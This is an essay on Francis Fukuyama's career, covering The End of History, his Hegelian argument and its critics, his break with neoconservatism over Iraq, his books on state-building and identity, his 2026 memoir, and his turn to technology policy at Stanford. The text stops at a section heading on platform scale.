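# Francis Fukuyama's career, from The End of History to technology policy at Stanford

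## How did Fukuyama come to write The End of History?

Francis Fukuyama, born in Chicago in 1952, is an American political scientist. In 1989 he argued that liberal democracy, meaning elected government combined with legally protected individual rights, is the end point of humanity's ideological development. He has spent much of the time since defending and amending that claim. As of December 2026 he holds the Olivier Nomellini senior fellowship at Stanford, in the university's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies (FSI). Michael Feinberg introduced him by that title on 1 December in Lawfare's *Philosophy in the Real World* (2026). In September, FSI's *In the Realm of the Last Man* (2026), a notice for the launch of his memoir of that name, also listed him as director of Stanford's master's programme in international policy. An August interview with the political scientist Yascha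 Mounk touched on post-retirement plans, but Fukuyama has evidently not retired yet.

### From classics to Soviet policy

Fukuyama earned his first degree, in classics, at Cornell, where his most important teacher was Allan Bloom. Like his own mentor, Leo Strauss, Bloom taught political philosophy by having students read Plato or Rousseau as people who might be right about how to live, rather than as products of their time. According to a September 2026 interview in the British magazine Prospect, Fukuyama arrived at Cornell with his father's left-wing pacifism and grew more conservative there, while most new students were moving left. Bloom had also edited the English edition of Alexandre Kojève's lectures on Hegel, which Fukuyama later drew on for his idea of an end of history.

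After Cornell he went to Yale to study comparative literature, and spent six months in Paris around the theorists whom American literature departments were then discovering. He told Reisz in *Francis Fukuyama* (2022) that he attended Jacques Derrida's lectures and a seminar by Roland Barthes. He now says he gave this up because French theory was "bullshit", and that he put down Foucault and Lacan and picked up Churchill's history of the Second World War. This is his account in his seventies of a decision he made in his twenties, and he was milder when he spoke to Reisz four years earlier. He called Foucault brilliant then, but objected that Foucault offered no way to tell objective science from science that an elite manipulates. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Francis Fukuyama's New Memoir Traces Five Decades of Political Thought* describes the episode as a turn from French postmodernism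 toward Straussian political theory, though it was more of a return, since he had studied with Bloom before he went to Paris.

At Harvard, Fukuyama took a doctorate in political science under Samuel Huntington, who studied how states gain and lose political order. He also studied with Harvey Mansfield, a political philosopher whose way of reading was closer to Bloom's. For his thesis, Fukuyama moved away from philosophy to study Moscow's threats to intervene in the Middle East, from the Suez crisis of 1956 to the October War of 1973. In the thesis, subtitled *A Study of Soviet Risk-Taking*, he examined how much danger Soviet leaders would accept in carrying out such threats.

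This made him a Soviet specialist, and the RAND Corporation, a California research institute with close ties to the US military, employed many of them. He was an intern there in 1978, and later joined the staff. He also worked twice on the Policy Planning Staff, the State Department's small office for longer-range thinking. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Francis Fukuyama*, his current staff profile, lists both employers without dates or rank, but his older biographical notes put him on RAND's staff in 1979–80, 1983–89 and 1995–96. They put him on the Policy Planning Staff in 1981–82, as a regular member working on the Middle East, and again in 1989, as deputy director for European political-military affairs. In 1981–82 he was also on the US delegation to the Egyptian-Israeli talks on Palestinian autonomy. Between his two periods at the State Department, he wrote at RAND about Soviet policy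 in the Third World, where by the mid-1980s Soviet writers were themselves beginning to doubt that their poor and expensive allies were worth having.

Fukuyama was moving from RAND to the State Department when he first gave the essay as a lecture, in February 1989, at the University of Chicago, where Bloom by then taught. By the summer, when *The National Interest* printed it as "The End of History?", Fukuyama was deputy director of the department's Policy Planning Staff. Louis Menand's New Yorker article *Francis Fukuyama Postpones the End of History* (2018) shows how unlikely the essay's success was. *The National Interest* had a circulation of six thousand, and hardly anyone outside the study of the Soviet Union knew Fukuyama's name. Irving Kristol, a leading neoconservative, had founded the magazine four years earlier. The neoconservatives were policy intellectuals who favoured using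 American power, including force, against hostile dictatorships, and Fukuyama belonged to their circle until he broke with it over Iraq in 2004.

The magazine's editors ran replies alongside the essay, including one by Bloom, according to EBSCO's reference biography. The mainstream press picked up the argument, the *New York Times Magazine* profiled Fukuyama, and within months people in Britain and France were debating it. His government post probably helped, since readers could take the essay as a hint of what the new Bush administration thought. The timing probably helped too, because the Berlin Wall fell that November and the essay, written while the Soviet bloc still stood, began to look like a forecast.

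The book followed in 1992. Reisz calls Fukuyama a RAND employee that year, but the RAND staff dates in the biographical notes don't include 1992, so a looser tie, such as a consultancy, seems more likely. He had left government by then and did not become a professor until 1996, when he took his first chair, at George Mason University.

### The argument

Most of the trouble with the thesis comes from the words "end" and "history." In another interview of the 2026 series, Fukuyama told Mounk that by "history" he means roughly what people now call modernization or development, a pattern that unfolds over centuries and has a direction. By "end" he means the target of that development. Wars and coups continue, but if he is right, people stop arguing about which kind of society is worth aiming at.

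The idea that history has a direction comes from Hegel, the German philosopher of the early nineteenth century. Hegel held that people can understand a belief or an institution only by placing it in its historical context. Nearly everyone once accepted kings, and many cultures practised slavery without seeing anything wrong in it, but hardly anyone now defends slavery or any monarchy other than a constitutional one. Hegel thought such changes happen because each political order contains a contradiction it cannot resolve. The contradiction produces a crisis, and people build a new order that tries to overcome it. An order without such a contradiction would have nothing to push it further. Fukuyama argues that liberal democracy is such an order, which commits him to two separate claims, that no rival system is better and that liberal democracy has no fatal flaw of its own.

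Fukuyama took his reading of Hegel from Kojève, a Russian émigré whose seminar in 1930s Paris drew much of the next generation of French thinkers, and who later became an official working on European integration. Marx had kept Hegel's idea that history progresses, but thought it was driven by material interest, in the form of conflict over who owns the means of production. Kojève replaced material interest with the struggle for recognition. He imagined history starting with a fight between two early humans, each trying to make the other acknowledge him as superior rather than to win food or land. The winner becomes a master and the loser a slave, but neither gets the recognition he wanted. The slave receives none, and the master receives it only from someone he regards as less than human, so it is worth little to him.

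The way out is for everyone to recognise everyone else as an equal. Kojève thought the French Revolution had first made this the principle of a political order, in the form of universal rights. He therefore dated the end of history to 1806, when Napoleon defeated the old Prussian monarchy at Jena, even though Hitler and Stalin were in power when he made the argument. Fukuyama thinks the date was playful but that Kojève was serious in arguing that, once the idea had emerged, the rest of the world only had to catch up. He notes that even China, by calling itself a People's Republic, concedes that legitimacy comes from the people.

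That example shows how widely the principle has spread, but a government can claim to rule in the name of equal citizens and never let them vote it out. Universal lip service to equality is therefore much stronger evidence for Kojève's claim about ideas than for Fukuyama's claim about liberal democracy, which is a set of institutions.

Fukuyama went back further, to Plato, for the psychology behind this argument. In the *Republic*, Socrates divides the soul into desire, reason and thymos, which is often translated as spiritedness or anger and makes people want respect. Fukuyama coined two words for its forms, isothymia for the desire to be recognised as an equal and megalothymia for the desire to be recognised as superior.

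Fukuyama draws partly on experiments to argue that isothymia is distinct from material want. One player receives a sum, such as $100, and proposes a split; if the other refuses, neither keeps anything. (Fukuyama calls this the dictator game, but it is the ultimatum game. In the dictator game, the second player cannot refuse.) Someone who cared only about money would accept a single cent, but people often reject offers they find insulting, even though they lose money by doing so. He makes the same point about gay marriage. Civil unions could have dealt with inheritance and survivors' rights, but couples still wanted marriage because a separate legal status implied that their love ranked lower.

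In Fukuyama's account, communism failed both economically and by denying people any share in governing. He grants that the Soviet-bloc countries were fairly rich by world standards, though they fell behind the capitalist world in high technology. They gave people jobs, an income and health care, and left them fairly free in small decisions about themselves and their families. But a small party elite decided everything important, and nobody could criticise it. Liberal democracy, he argues, satisfies isothymia because it combines individual rights with collective self-government, so the state acknowledges each citizen as someone whose judgement counts.

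The 1992 book combined this with an economic argument that modern science and industry push every country toward markets and an educated middle class, which then asks for recognition as well as income. Fukuyama could point to the collapse of communism and, as Reisz recounts, to recent moves toward democracy in Portugal, Spain, Greece, Argentina and South Africa. He also expected technology to help, since the personal computer seemed likely to spread information more widely.

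Megalothymia, the desire to be recognized as superior to others, remained a problem for Fukuyama's argument because equal recognition cannot satisfy it. A society that did satisfy everyone might also be a poor place to live. To describe that danger, Fukuyama borrowed Nietzsche's Last Man, a comfortable person without ambition who has nothing left to struggle for. He had already raised the worry in the original essay, writing that the end of history "will be a very sad time", with no more call for courage or idealism. He ended the essay by wondering whether the prospect of centuries of boredom might get history started again. In the book, he devoted five chapters to the problem. He also argued that a liberal society gives ambitious people harmless outlets, above all business, and named Donald Trump, then a property developer, as an example of such ambition.

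### The return of authoritarian rule

Fukuyama wrote in 2006 that people had criticised his hypothesis "from every conceivable point of view". Many critics only listed events, such as the September 11 attacks or the Iraq War. His distinction between history and events answers this objection, and he was still explaining it at Stanford in September 2026. *Francis Fukuyama reflects on intellectual life in memoir talk* (Corona Mendez, 2026) reports that he described his memoir there as a last attempt to correct the record. The historian Samuel Moyn does not think the misreading excuses Fukuyama. In *Francis Fukuyama Between Meme and Man* (2026), Moyn argues that by setting out to revive Hegel's philosophy of history, Fukuyama misled too many people about the meaning of the last forty years, and would have done so even without the slogan.

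A better objection accepts the definitions but points out that if development leads to liberal democracy, more and more countries should be adopting it and keeping it. The Nation's *The Liberal Discontents of Francis Fukuyama* cites critics who point to nationalist authoritarianism in Russia, China, Turkey, Poland and Hungary, and to Western governments that seem unable to perform basic functions. The list is already partly out of date, since Hungarian voters have removed Viktor Orbán. But democracy has been in general retreat for about two decades, more than half the time since the essay came out.

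In 2026, Fukuyama argues that a political system can survive without being a real competitor to liberal democracy. To compete, it must satisfy its people over the long run and be something other societies could adopt. He thinks Iran fails this test because a society without freedom can buy or copy technology but will struggle to advance it. Mounk adds that Iran's kind of theocracy appeals only where people are Muslim. Fukuyama has considered China the hard case from the beginning, and it has raised living standards faster than any Western democracy did. But he doubts that its system would work outside countries with a Confucian inheritance or that its growth will last. He also notes that Japan and South Korea export films and music that are popular worldwide, while China exports almost everything except culture. He takes this as a sign of what China loses by lacking freedom.

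The point about culture is the weakest of these. Many countries that export no pop music are stable, and nobody knows whether a shortage of it has ever caused a government to lose its citizens' loyalty. The point about export is stronger, since an ideology that only one civilisation can use is hardly a universal rival. Even so, it supports only half of the thesis, because China can still show that a rich, educated country need not become a democracy, even if nobody imitates it.

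Fukuyama concedes this. In the book he relied on a version of modernization theory, which holds that rising incomes create a middle class that then demands political rights, as happened in South Korea. China passed the relevant income level years ago, and he sees no great demand from its middle class to open up the system, although repression may be hiding one. He says the theory "has simply been disproven". The 1992 argument had two bases, and this leaves only recognition. He would say he had been wrong if, in a generation or two, America has decayed into messy anarchy and China still leads the world. That is a fair test, though he says he will not be around to see the result.

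### People who will not settle for equality

The other serious objection concerns problems within liberal democracies. The economist Benn Steil gave the sharpest recent version of it in October 2026, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Fukuyama, Thiel, and the Revenge of the Last Man*. Fukuyama now says that readers ignored his warning about stresses within the liberal order. Steil replies that the warning was a passing speculation about bored people in the future, and that Fukuyama has exaggerated its importance to rescue a failed thesis.

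Steil is mostly wrong on the narrow charge. Fukuyama gave the subject five chapters, half of a title and the last lines of the 1989 essay, which is more than a passing speculation. He also did not drop it and return only when it became useful. First Things' *Fukuyama v. Fukuyama* quotes him writing in 1995 that the fear of becoming a Last Man could restart history. The contrast between boredom and systemic stress is also weak, because in Fukuyama's scheme people feel bored when society gives their thymos no outlet. In Jacobin's *Francis Fukuyama Is Welcoming History Back* (2026), Matt McManus, a reviewer with no sympathy for free-market triumphalism, even credits the book with a prescient account of right-wing populism.

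Steil could have argued more strongly that Fukuyama offered a warning but not a theory. In an interview about twenty-five years after the book, Fukuyama admitted that he had no theory of how democracies go backward when he wrote it. History News Network's *The man who declared the 'end of history' fears for democracy's future* reproduces the interview. He had seen that some people would be dissatisfied, but had not worked out how they might take over a party or weaken a court.

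Steil's example, Peter Thiel, is a stronger criticism than his charge of opportunism. Fukuyama had written that making money keeps restless people out of politics, where they might do real harm. Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and Palantir and was the first outside investor in Facebook, is the sort of person this should have applied to, but he used his fortune to finance the campaigns of Donald Trump, JD Vance and other Republicans. In 2012 Thiel told Fukuyama in a public conversation that the end of history seemed very much true, but by 2024 he was citing China and saying the book had got it completely wrong.

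Thiel is only one investor and proves little about investors in general, but he doesn't need to be typical to matter, because a fortune like his can give an ambitious person the means to enter politics at a level where few others can compete. The safety valve in the 1992 book therefore looks unreliable, and Trump's career shows this at least as well as Thiel's. If anything, Thiel's example supports the worry that the safety valve was meant to relieve. His motives should be treated with some caution, since he explains his politics by the rise of socialists among the Democrats and the need to free technology from regulation, while the wish for superior recognition is a motive that others attribute to him.

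Fukuyama reads the populist right in general the same way. At Stanford he attributed the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol to a deep human desire to experience struggle. In the memoir, according to Jacobin's *Francis Fukuyama*, he treats Trump and Vladimir Putin as men who look back to heroic conflict and reject the constraints of liberal democracy. His main argument is that hardship does not explain the anger, so something like thymos must. Americans were desperate during the Great Depression and still did not turn to an authoritarian demagogue. Today, he says, material conditions have never been better, yet many voters reject the ideas that produced them.

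The inference depends on its premise, which the critics in The Nation would reject, since they see severe inequality and widespread unhappiness behind the backlash. Mounk also put other explanations to Fukuyama, including demographic change, social media and the failures of elites, and Fukuyama did not rule them out. He distinguished extrinsic troubles, such as a pandemic or an invasion, which better policy might deal with, from intrinsic ones, which arise from liberalism itself. If the intrinsic troubles turn out to be decisive, people will have to look for something beyond the end of history. He calls this the real counterargument to what he wrote in 1989, and more plausible now than it was then. He also sees some merit in the point made by Huntington, his old supervisor, that American democracy drew on a Protestant culture it did not create and cannot easily replace. The distinction is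 a clear way to sort the explanations, but it does not settle whether the present crisis is extrinsic or intrinsic, and Fukuyama does not claim to know.

Most recently, Fukuyama has suggested that the end of history may be cyclical. He told Prospect that living under an illiberal government is one of the strongest reasons to believe in liberalism, and that people who grew up after 1989 lack that experience. Young Poles can imagine that Brussels is the real dictatorship because they never lived under one. So each society may have to try the alternatives from time to time, learn how bad they are, and return to liberalism. This view fits the last twenty years better than the original thesis did, and it keeps the claim that nobody has found anything better. But it gives up the idea that the contest between systems ever ends, and it assumes that societies will still be able to return. Fukuyama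 was less hopeful about this in the 1995 essay, where he wrote that a restarted history would be much more terrible than the old one because "modern weapons cannot be uninvented."

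## How did later jobs and books change Fukuyama's view of democracy?

In 1995, the year of that warning, Fukuyama also published *Trust*, which used culture to explain something his end-of-history thesis had left open: why some countries did so much better than others if most were going to end up with markets and elections. He argued that people in Japan, Germany and the United States cooperate readily with strangers and so build large private companies, whereas people in China or southern Italy trust mainly their relatives and build family firms, which seldom outgrow the family without help from the state.

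The following year he became a professor of public policy at George Mason University, in Virginia, where he stayed until 2000. There he wrote *The Great Disruption* (1999), about why crime, family breakdown and distrust had risen across the rich world since the 1960s. He blamed the shift from an industrial to an information economy, along with the contraceptive pill and women's move into paid work. He expected societies to recover, because people are naturally inclined to make rules for living together. American crime was already falling when the book came out, but Americans' trust in one another has not recovered.

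### Biotechnology and equal rights

Fukuyama expected human nature to repair society, so it mattered whether human nature would stay the same. In 1999, he looked back on ten years of objections to his thesis and decided that the only unanswerable one was that history could not end as long as natural science went on. He developed this idea in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). By then he had moved to the School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS), the Johns Hopkins graduate school in Washington, where he taught from 2001 to 2010 and directed the international development programme. President George W. Bush had also appointed him to the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the White House on subjects such as cloning and stem cells, and he served on it from 2001 to 2004.

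In 1992, Fukuyama assumed that everyone wants recognition, because thymos is part of human nature. A drug or genetic change that altered this desire would remove the reason he gave for why liberal democracy satisfies people. He thought drugs were already doing this in a small way. Prozac gave people self-esteem without requiring them to earn anyone's respect, and Ritalin made restless boys easier to manage.

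Fukuyama's larger worry was about equal rights. He argued that people have equal rights because they share something that remains when we ignore accidents such as class, skin colour and talent. He called it Factor X, meaning the whole human combination of reason, feeling and moral choice rather than any single trait. If rich parents could buy better genes for their children, and those children passed them on, the rich might eventually differ from everyone else by birth as well as upbringing. Borrowing an image from Thomas Jefferson, he asked what would happen to political rights if we could breed some people with saddles on their backs and others with boots and spurs.

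Logically, equal rights do not seem to require equal abilities, since more intelligent people do not get extra votes. Fukuyama's Factor X is too vague to overturn this point. His worry is more convincing as a prediction about politics. People came to accept the equality of races and sexes partly because the supposed natural differences turned out to be false or irrelevant, and a real inherited gap in ability would give defenders of privilege an argument they now lack.

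Fukuyama wanted to ban reproductive cloning outright and regulate most other human biotechnology. American rules at the time applied mainly to federally funded research and left private fertility clinics largely alone, so he proposed a new agency with authority over both. It would let doctors use the new techniques to treat disease but restrict their use to make healthy people taller or cleverer. Critics said nobody could draw that line. He answered that regulators already do, for example by allowing Ritalin for attention disorders but not for students who want to study all night. He expected national rules to come first and international agreements later. He worried much less about information technology than about biotechnology.

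First Things complained in 2023 that the older Fukuyama disregards the limits on technological progress that he had once been careful to set. The complaint fairly describes the first few books he wrote after setting those limits. They hardly mention human enhancement, and by then he was writing about Iraq.

### The break over Iraq

Fukuyama had written a study of Iraq's relations with Moscow as a RAND intern, but he says he paid little attention to the country in the 1990s and was more interested in civil wars and peacekeeping. In a 2026 interview he told Mounk that he signed a letter on Iraq that his friend William Kristol was circulating, and that to his embarrassment he had not thought carefully about it. Kristol, a son of Irving Kristol, ran a hawkish group called the Project for the New American Century. The other signatories of the *Letter to President Clinton on Iraq* (1998) were Elliott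 Abrams, Richard Armitage, Donald Rumsfeld, Paul Wolfowitz and thirteen others. They argued that containment was failing and that the United States should aim to remove Saddam Hussein, by military action if diplomacy failed. They dismissed the "misguided insistence on unanimity in the UN Security Council" and did not discuss who would govern Iraq afterwards.

Fukuyama signed two letters, though he talks about only one. He signed the second on 20 September 2001, nine days after the attacks on New York and Washington, joining about forty others in calling on President Bush to make a determined effort to remove Saddam Hussein. Kagan and Kristol (2001), in *Right War*, made the same demand and added that removing Saddam might require American force. Inattention is a weaker excuse for signing the second letter than the first, because by then war was a real possibility.

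His doubts grew as the invasion of Iraq approached. He had no objection to removing a dictator by force, which had worked against Hitler, but he did not see how the Americans would restore order. Steve Hosmer, a former Air Force officer who was his mentor at RAND, had taught him that the public supports an intervention for a year or two, then loses interest and wants to leave, after which the occupied country collapses. Fukuyama saw this pattern in the Philippines, Nicaragua and Vietnam. Many of his friends had been in government when the Berlin Wall fell, and he thinks they expected Iraqis to celebrate in the streets as East Europeans had. He recalls writing in the *Washington Post* shortly before the war that the United States should not invade without a Security Council resolution, nearly the opposite of what he had signed in 1998.

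Fukuyama also told Mounk that democratising Iraq was on nobody's agenda until the occupation went wrong. The 1998 letter supports this, since it is entirely about weapons and security. But in February 2003, before the invasion, Bush argued that a free Iraq would be an example to the region. Fukuyama himself wrote in 2006 that democratising the Middle East had been part of Bush's doctrine and that the neoconservatives had pushed for it.

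His memory of the break is also a little off. He places it "sometime in 2003", at a formal dinner of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), the think tank at the centre of neoconservative support for the war. He recalls everybody there praising the war's success while insurgents were killing American soldiers, and wondering what these people were smoking. According to the White House's *VP Remarks at the AEI Annual Dinner* (2004), Vice President Dick Cheney presented the institute's Irving Kristol Award to the columnist Charles Krauthammer on 10 February 2004. Fukuyama's own 2004 essay in The National Interest, *The Neoconservative Moment*, dates Krauthammer's speech to the same month, and Jacob Heilbrunn's review of the memoir in Washington Monthly also puts the dinner in 2004. The institute held its 2003 dinner three weeks before the invasion, so guests could not have been praising the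 war's success there. The dinner he remembers was almost certainly the one in February 2004, though he may have merged it with a conference he remembers from the same period.

Fukuyama and Krauthammer, who had sat together on the Bioethics Council, never agreed about what Krauthammer said that night. In 2004 Fukuyama wrote that the speech gave the impression of unqualified success in the war, because Krauthammer passed over the missing weapons, the insurgency and the cost. He later made the stronger claim that the speech treated the war as a "virtually unqualified success". In *Fukuyama took wrong turn on road to Damascus*, Krauthammer mocked the story of a sudden conversion. He called Fukuyama's later claim a fabrication that anyone could check, since C-SPAN had broadcast the speech, and said the talk was theoretical and not about Iraq. His defence works against that claim but doesn't really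 answer the earlier complaint about what he left out.

The 2004 essay better explains why Fukuyama left neoconservatism. Neoconservatives had warned for a generation that social planners cannot foresee the effects of their programmes. Fukuyama asked how Washington could bring democracy to Iraq if it could not raise test scores in its own schools. He counted about eighteen American attempts at nation-building since 1899 and found only three clear successes, in Germany, Japan and South Korea. American troops stayed in all three, and Germany and Japan already had strong states, so the Americans only had to make them legitimate again. Krauthammer's rule was to risk American lives and spend money on democracy only where an enemy posed a mortal threat to freedom. Fukuyama replied that Iraq had never threatened the existence of the United States, and that the rule gave little help in deciding who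 did. Krauthammer answered in The National Interest (*In Defense of Democratic Realism*) that Fukuyama was attacking a broader doctrine than his own and that September 11 had begun a new existential struggle.

According to The American Prospect, Fukuyama voted for the Democrat John Kerry in November 2004. He never spoke to Krauthammer again, and his friendship with Kristol resumed only after Kristol turned against Trump. In the memoir he says that he should have spoken up earlier, but that "a mental block against taking a public stand" against old friends stopped him. His explanation seems honest, and it means he mostly kept his foresight private. When he published his criticism in the summer of 2004, the occupation was more than a year old and visibly failing.

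Fukuyama completed his break with neoconservatism in *After Neoconservatism*, an essay adapted from his book *America at the Crossroads* and published in the *New York Times Magazine* on 19 February 2006. He wrote that two neoconservative principles had always been in potential conflict, the distrust of social engineering and the belief that American power can serve moral ends. The sudden collapse of communism led neoconservatives to favor the second, because it suggested that every dictatorship was hollow and would fall with a push. They came to see democracy as a default condition to which societies return, when it actually requires a long process of building institutions. Fukuyama called neoconservatism "something I can no longer support", but kept its belief in universal human rights. He proposed a "realistic Wilsonianism" that would promote democracy through aid and diplomacy, work through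 overlapping international institutions, and wait for demand from inside each country.

He also used the essay to separate *The End of History* from the war. He wrote that his own argument was a kind of Marxist one, in which modernization slowly produces a demand for political participation. Kristol and Kagan, by contrast, were Leninists who thought that power and will could push history along. The contrast is fair, but it makes his whole thesis depend on the claim about modernization, which he has since conceded that China disproves.

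In *The End of Neoconservatism*, Cirincione (2006) responded to the essay that if Fukuyama was right and the movement was dying, good riddance. The Nation's *Inside Man* was less enthusiastic. It noted that many second thoughts about the war had already been published, and that Fukuyama's drew attention partly because he was famous and had defected.

### How states form and decay

Fukuyama's explanation of the failure in Iraq led him to the larger problem of how states are built. In both Afghanistan and Iraq, the Americans had destroyed the state, which Max Weber defined as an organisation with a legitimate monopoly of force over a territory, and armed militias took its place. American officials did not know how to build a new one. Fukuyama told Mounk that they were used to thinking about how to limit a state and took for granted that it would exist. He found that people in his own discipline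 also studied voting, legislatures and public opinion but seldom asked how a government acquires the power to do anything. He now calls that power state capacity. In a short 2004 book, *State-Building*, he distinguished it from the range of things a government tries to do, since a government can attempt very little and still do it badly.

Fukuyama gave his full answer in two volumes, *The Origins of Political Order* (2011) and *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014), both published after he moved to Stanford in 2010. He argues that a good political order needs three institutions: an effective state that can carry out its decisions, the rule of law, which binds rulers as well as subjects, and accountability, which makes the government answer to the people it governs. These institutions arose separately, and many countries have one without the others.

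To explain how the state developed, Fukuyama relied on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced the modern European state to military competition. Early rulers governed through relatives and friends, which Weber called patrimonial rule. A king with dangerous neighbours has a strong reason to appoint competent people instead, because he may lose the war and his life if he puts an incompetent cousin in charge of the army. He also needs to tax land to pay the army, which requires officials to survey who owns it and collect the taxes. If the danger lasts long enough, an impersonal administration replaces the ruler's household. Fukuyama gives the American Civil War as a late example. Abraham Lincoln lost battles under generals he had appointed as political favours before he found Ulysses Grant.

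China went through this process some two thousand years before Europe. Around 1000 BC it had perhaps a thousand political units, and by the Warring States period only seven were left. One of them, Qin, had gone furthest in rewarding soldiers for what they did in battle rather than for their birth, and in 221 BC it conquered the rest. Its officials then imposed central administration and uniform weights and measures on the whole empire. (Fukuyama sometimes adds the civil service examination, but the regular examination system came about eight hundred years later.)

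China also illustrates what he means by political decay, a term he took from Huntington. Institutions decay when they fail to adapt to new conditions, or when powerful people capture them for their families and friends, which he calls repatrimonialization. The Qin dynasty fell within fifteen years, but the Han emperors kept its system of administration, which worked for a long time. By the time the Han fell, in AD 220, great families had taken over much of the government. The military theory explains this well, since a unified empire has no equal neighbour that might defeat it if it appoints relatives instead of capable officials. The theory is less good at explaining why aristocrats remained dominant for centuries afterwards. China broke up again and its kingdoms fought one another, but aristocrats stayed in power for much of that time, so war alone evidently does not produce government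 by merit.

War does not explain the rule of law either. Chinese emperors issued legal codes, but the codes did not bind the emperors themselves. Fukuyama thinks law can bind a ruler only if its authority comes from a source the ruler does not control, which in Europe was the Catholic Church. In the investiture conflict, popes and emperors fought over who could appoint bishops, until the Concordat of Worms in 1122 left the Church largely independent. Meanwhile, scholars recovered the Roman law of Justinian and taught it in new law schools that no prince controlled. Accountability came later and partly by luck. English kings in the seventeenth century needed money from aristocrats and merchants who were strong enough to refuse it, and after a civil war and the revolution of 1688–89, Parliament had more power than the king.

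What Fukuyama calls "getting to Denmark", meaning becoming a prosperous, honest and well-governed democracy, depends on wars and church quarrels that no aid programme could repeat. Mounk objected that every country has an incentive to build a better army and better courts, but not all succeed. Fukuyama answered that he had no clear explanation, only a mixture of geography, culture and ideas. He still thinks that countries learn from each other's successes, and that development is less a matter of chance than the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson suggest. The Nation's *Getting to Denmark* objects that he keeps making a complicated history lead to liberal democracy, when the same history could show that liberal democracy is a fragile set of compromises.

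The second volume partly answers that objection, because its main present-day example of decay is the United States. Fukuyama argues that interest groups have captured much of Congress, that courts and lawsuits slow almost everything the government does, and that so many people can block a decision that the system has become a "vetocracy". In 1992 he had worried that people might grow bored with a working democracy, and by 2014 he was at least as worried that democracy would stop working.

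### Identity, liberalism and the memoir

In 2016, British voters chose to leave the European Union and Americans elected Trump. Fukuyama responded with *Identity* (2018), arguing that much of what looks like economic anger is a demand for dignity. He thought groups on the left and the right increasingly wanted recognition as distinct groups rather than as equal citizens, and he wanted democracies to build national identities broad enough to include everyone.

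In *Liberalism and Its Discontents* (2022), Fukuyama responded to attacks on liberalism from both the left and the right. He argued that liberal principles are sound but that people have carried them too far. His examples, according to Publishers Weekly, include free-market policies that reject even necessary regulation and a pursuit of self-fulfilment that attacks social traditions. Lawfare notes that he accepts that identity politics began as an attempt to extend liberalism's promises to people it had left out. He objects to later theorists who rejected individualism itself as a Western invention.

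Fukuyama's *In the Realm of the Last Man* came out in September 2026. According to Prospect, he begins it by accusing Trump of trying to make the United States authoritarian, though he doubts that Trump will succeed soon. Reviewers have mostly treated the book as a record of ideas rather than a life. One reviewer, quoted by the review aggregator Book Marks, found it disappointing as a memoir because Fukuyama loses interest in his own story around page 60. Moyn complained that it gives no hint of his emotions or relationships. Heilbrunn liked its cool, self-critical tone but was surprised that Fukuyama does not consider how much Israel mattered to the neoconservatives.

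The most pointed criticism comes from Byrnes (2026), whose New Republic review, *Francis Fukuyama's Failures of Imagination*, argues that Fukuyama can see the flaws in liberal democracy but cannot take seriously the kind of politics that might address them. Byrnes considers him complacent about the deeper problems, says he attacks straw-man versions of the people who want reform, and sees him as representative of centrists who are still fighting the last century's political battles.

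Fukuyama sounds less complacent than that in his own statements on reform. In a September interview with the socialist magazine Jacobin, Fukuyama, a former Reagan official, accepted the label of social democrat, with some qualifications. He said that decades of suspicion of the state, on the left as well as the right, had helped produce the present crisis, and he called New York's left-wing mayor, Zohran Mamdani, "politically pretty smart". He also wants to reform the civil service so that government is able to act, which people who want more redistribution would need too.

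It leaves open what the government should do with its power, and Byrnes has a point here. Fukuyama writes in the memoir, as quoted in Quillette's *Last Man Standing* (2026), that the problems of today's democracies are "ones of extraordinary affluence, rather than material deprivation or gross injustice". Someone who believes that will want the state to work better but see little need to change who benefits from it.

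## How did Fukuyama move into technology policy at Stanford?

Fukuyama went to Stanford to work on government and development, and took up technology policy only after several years there. Stanford CDDRL's *Democracy and development expert Francis Fukuyama joins FSI* dates his senior fellowship to July 2010 and places him in the institute's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL). His first projects followed from his books on the state. In 2012 he started one to find better measures of how well governments work, and in 2014 he brought over from Johns Hopkins a programme that trains public officials from developing countries. He became the center's director on 1 September 2015, succeeding Larry Diamond, and Stanford FSI's *Kathryn Stoner Named Mosbacher Director* gives 15 September 2021 as the day Stoner replaced him. Since 2019 he has also directed the Ford Dorsey Master's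 in International Policy, a two-year professional degree. (The *Journal of Democracy* called him director of FSI itself in 2021, which was a mistake.)

Fukuyama is connected to Stanford's Cyber Policy Center mainly through the Program on Democracy and the Internet, which is older than the center. He founded the programme after the 2016 election with the law professor Nathaniel Persily and the political scientist Rob Reich, using money from the Knight Foundation, as the center's *Profile* of Persily recounts. In his 2021 farewell note as CDDRL director, *Leadership Changes at CDDRL*, Fukuyama counted it among the initiatives that began there and later flourished elsewhere in the university. FSI set up the Cyber Policy Center in June 2019 under Persily and Dan Boneh, and the programme is now part of it. Fukuyama apparently holds no separate job at the center. Its website lists him under "Directors",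 but the titles beside his name are the ones he holds at FSI and the master's programme, and his October 2025 FSI biography, on the same site, mentions no post at the center.

### From the personal computer to the platforms

Fukuyama knew more about computers than most political scientists. He told Mounk in August 2026 that he has built his own PCs since the mid-1990s and has written programs several thousand lines long. He used design software to plan the furniture he made, and once modelled a whole Georgian house to see how the morning sun would fall on a piece. He also flies drones and builds robots from hobbyist circuit boards. He likes being able to repair his own machines because he thinks people have become too dependent on the big technology companies, and he hates that Apple makes its computers hard to open. Lately he has used Anthropic's Claude to write code, and he admits that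 he has forgotten much of the coding he once knew.

For a long time he also expected computers to help democracy. He told Mounk that oil, gas and mass production had suited centralised states, and that Stalin industrialised quickly by investing in factories that imitated North American and European ones. The personal computer seemed likely to reverse this by giving ordinary people access to information. He described the information technology revolution as "benign" even when he was calling for strict rules on biotechnology more than twenty years ago, according to *My Q&A with Francis Fukuyama on AI and liberal democracy*.

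He now thinks he missed two things. The internet removed the editors and other intermediaries who used to vouch for information, so people got much more of it, good and bad, with less help in telling the two apart. Size is also a bigger advantage in software than in manufacturing. Once a company has written a program, it can serve another million people at little extra cost, and he thinks this is why Google and Meta became so large. He does not say when he changed his mind, but 2016 is a reasonable guess, since Persily says many people saw the internet as a liberating technology until that year's election.

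These two complaints are in tension, because the loss of intermediaries would mean that society has too few gatekeepers, while the problem of scale would mean that a few companies have become gatekeepers for everyone. Fukuyama's eventual remedy makes most sense as an answer to both, since it would bring back gatekeepers but have many of them and let people choose.

### The working group on platform scale

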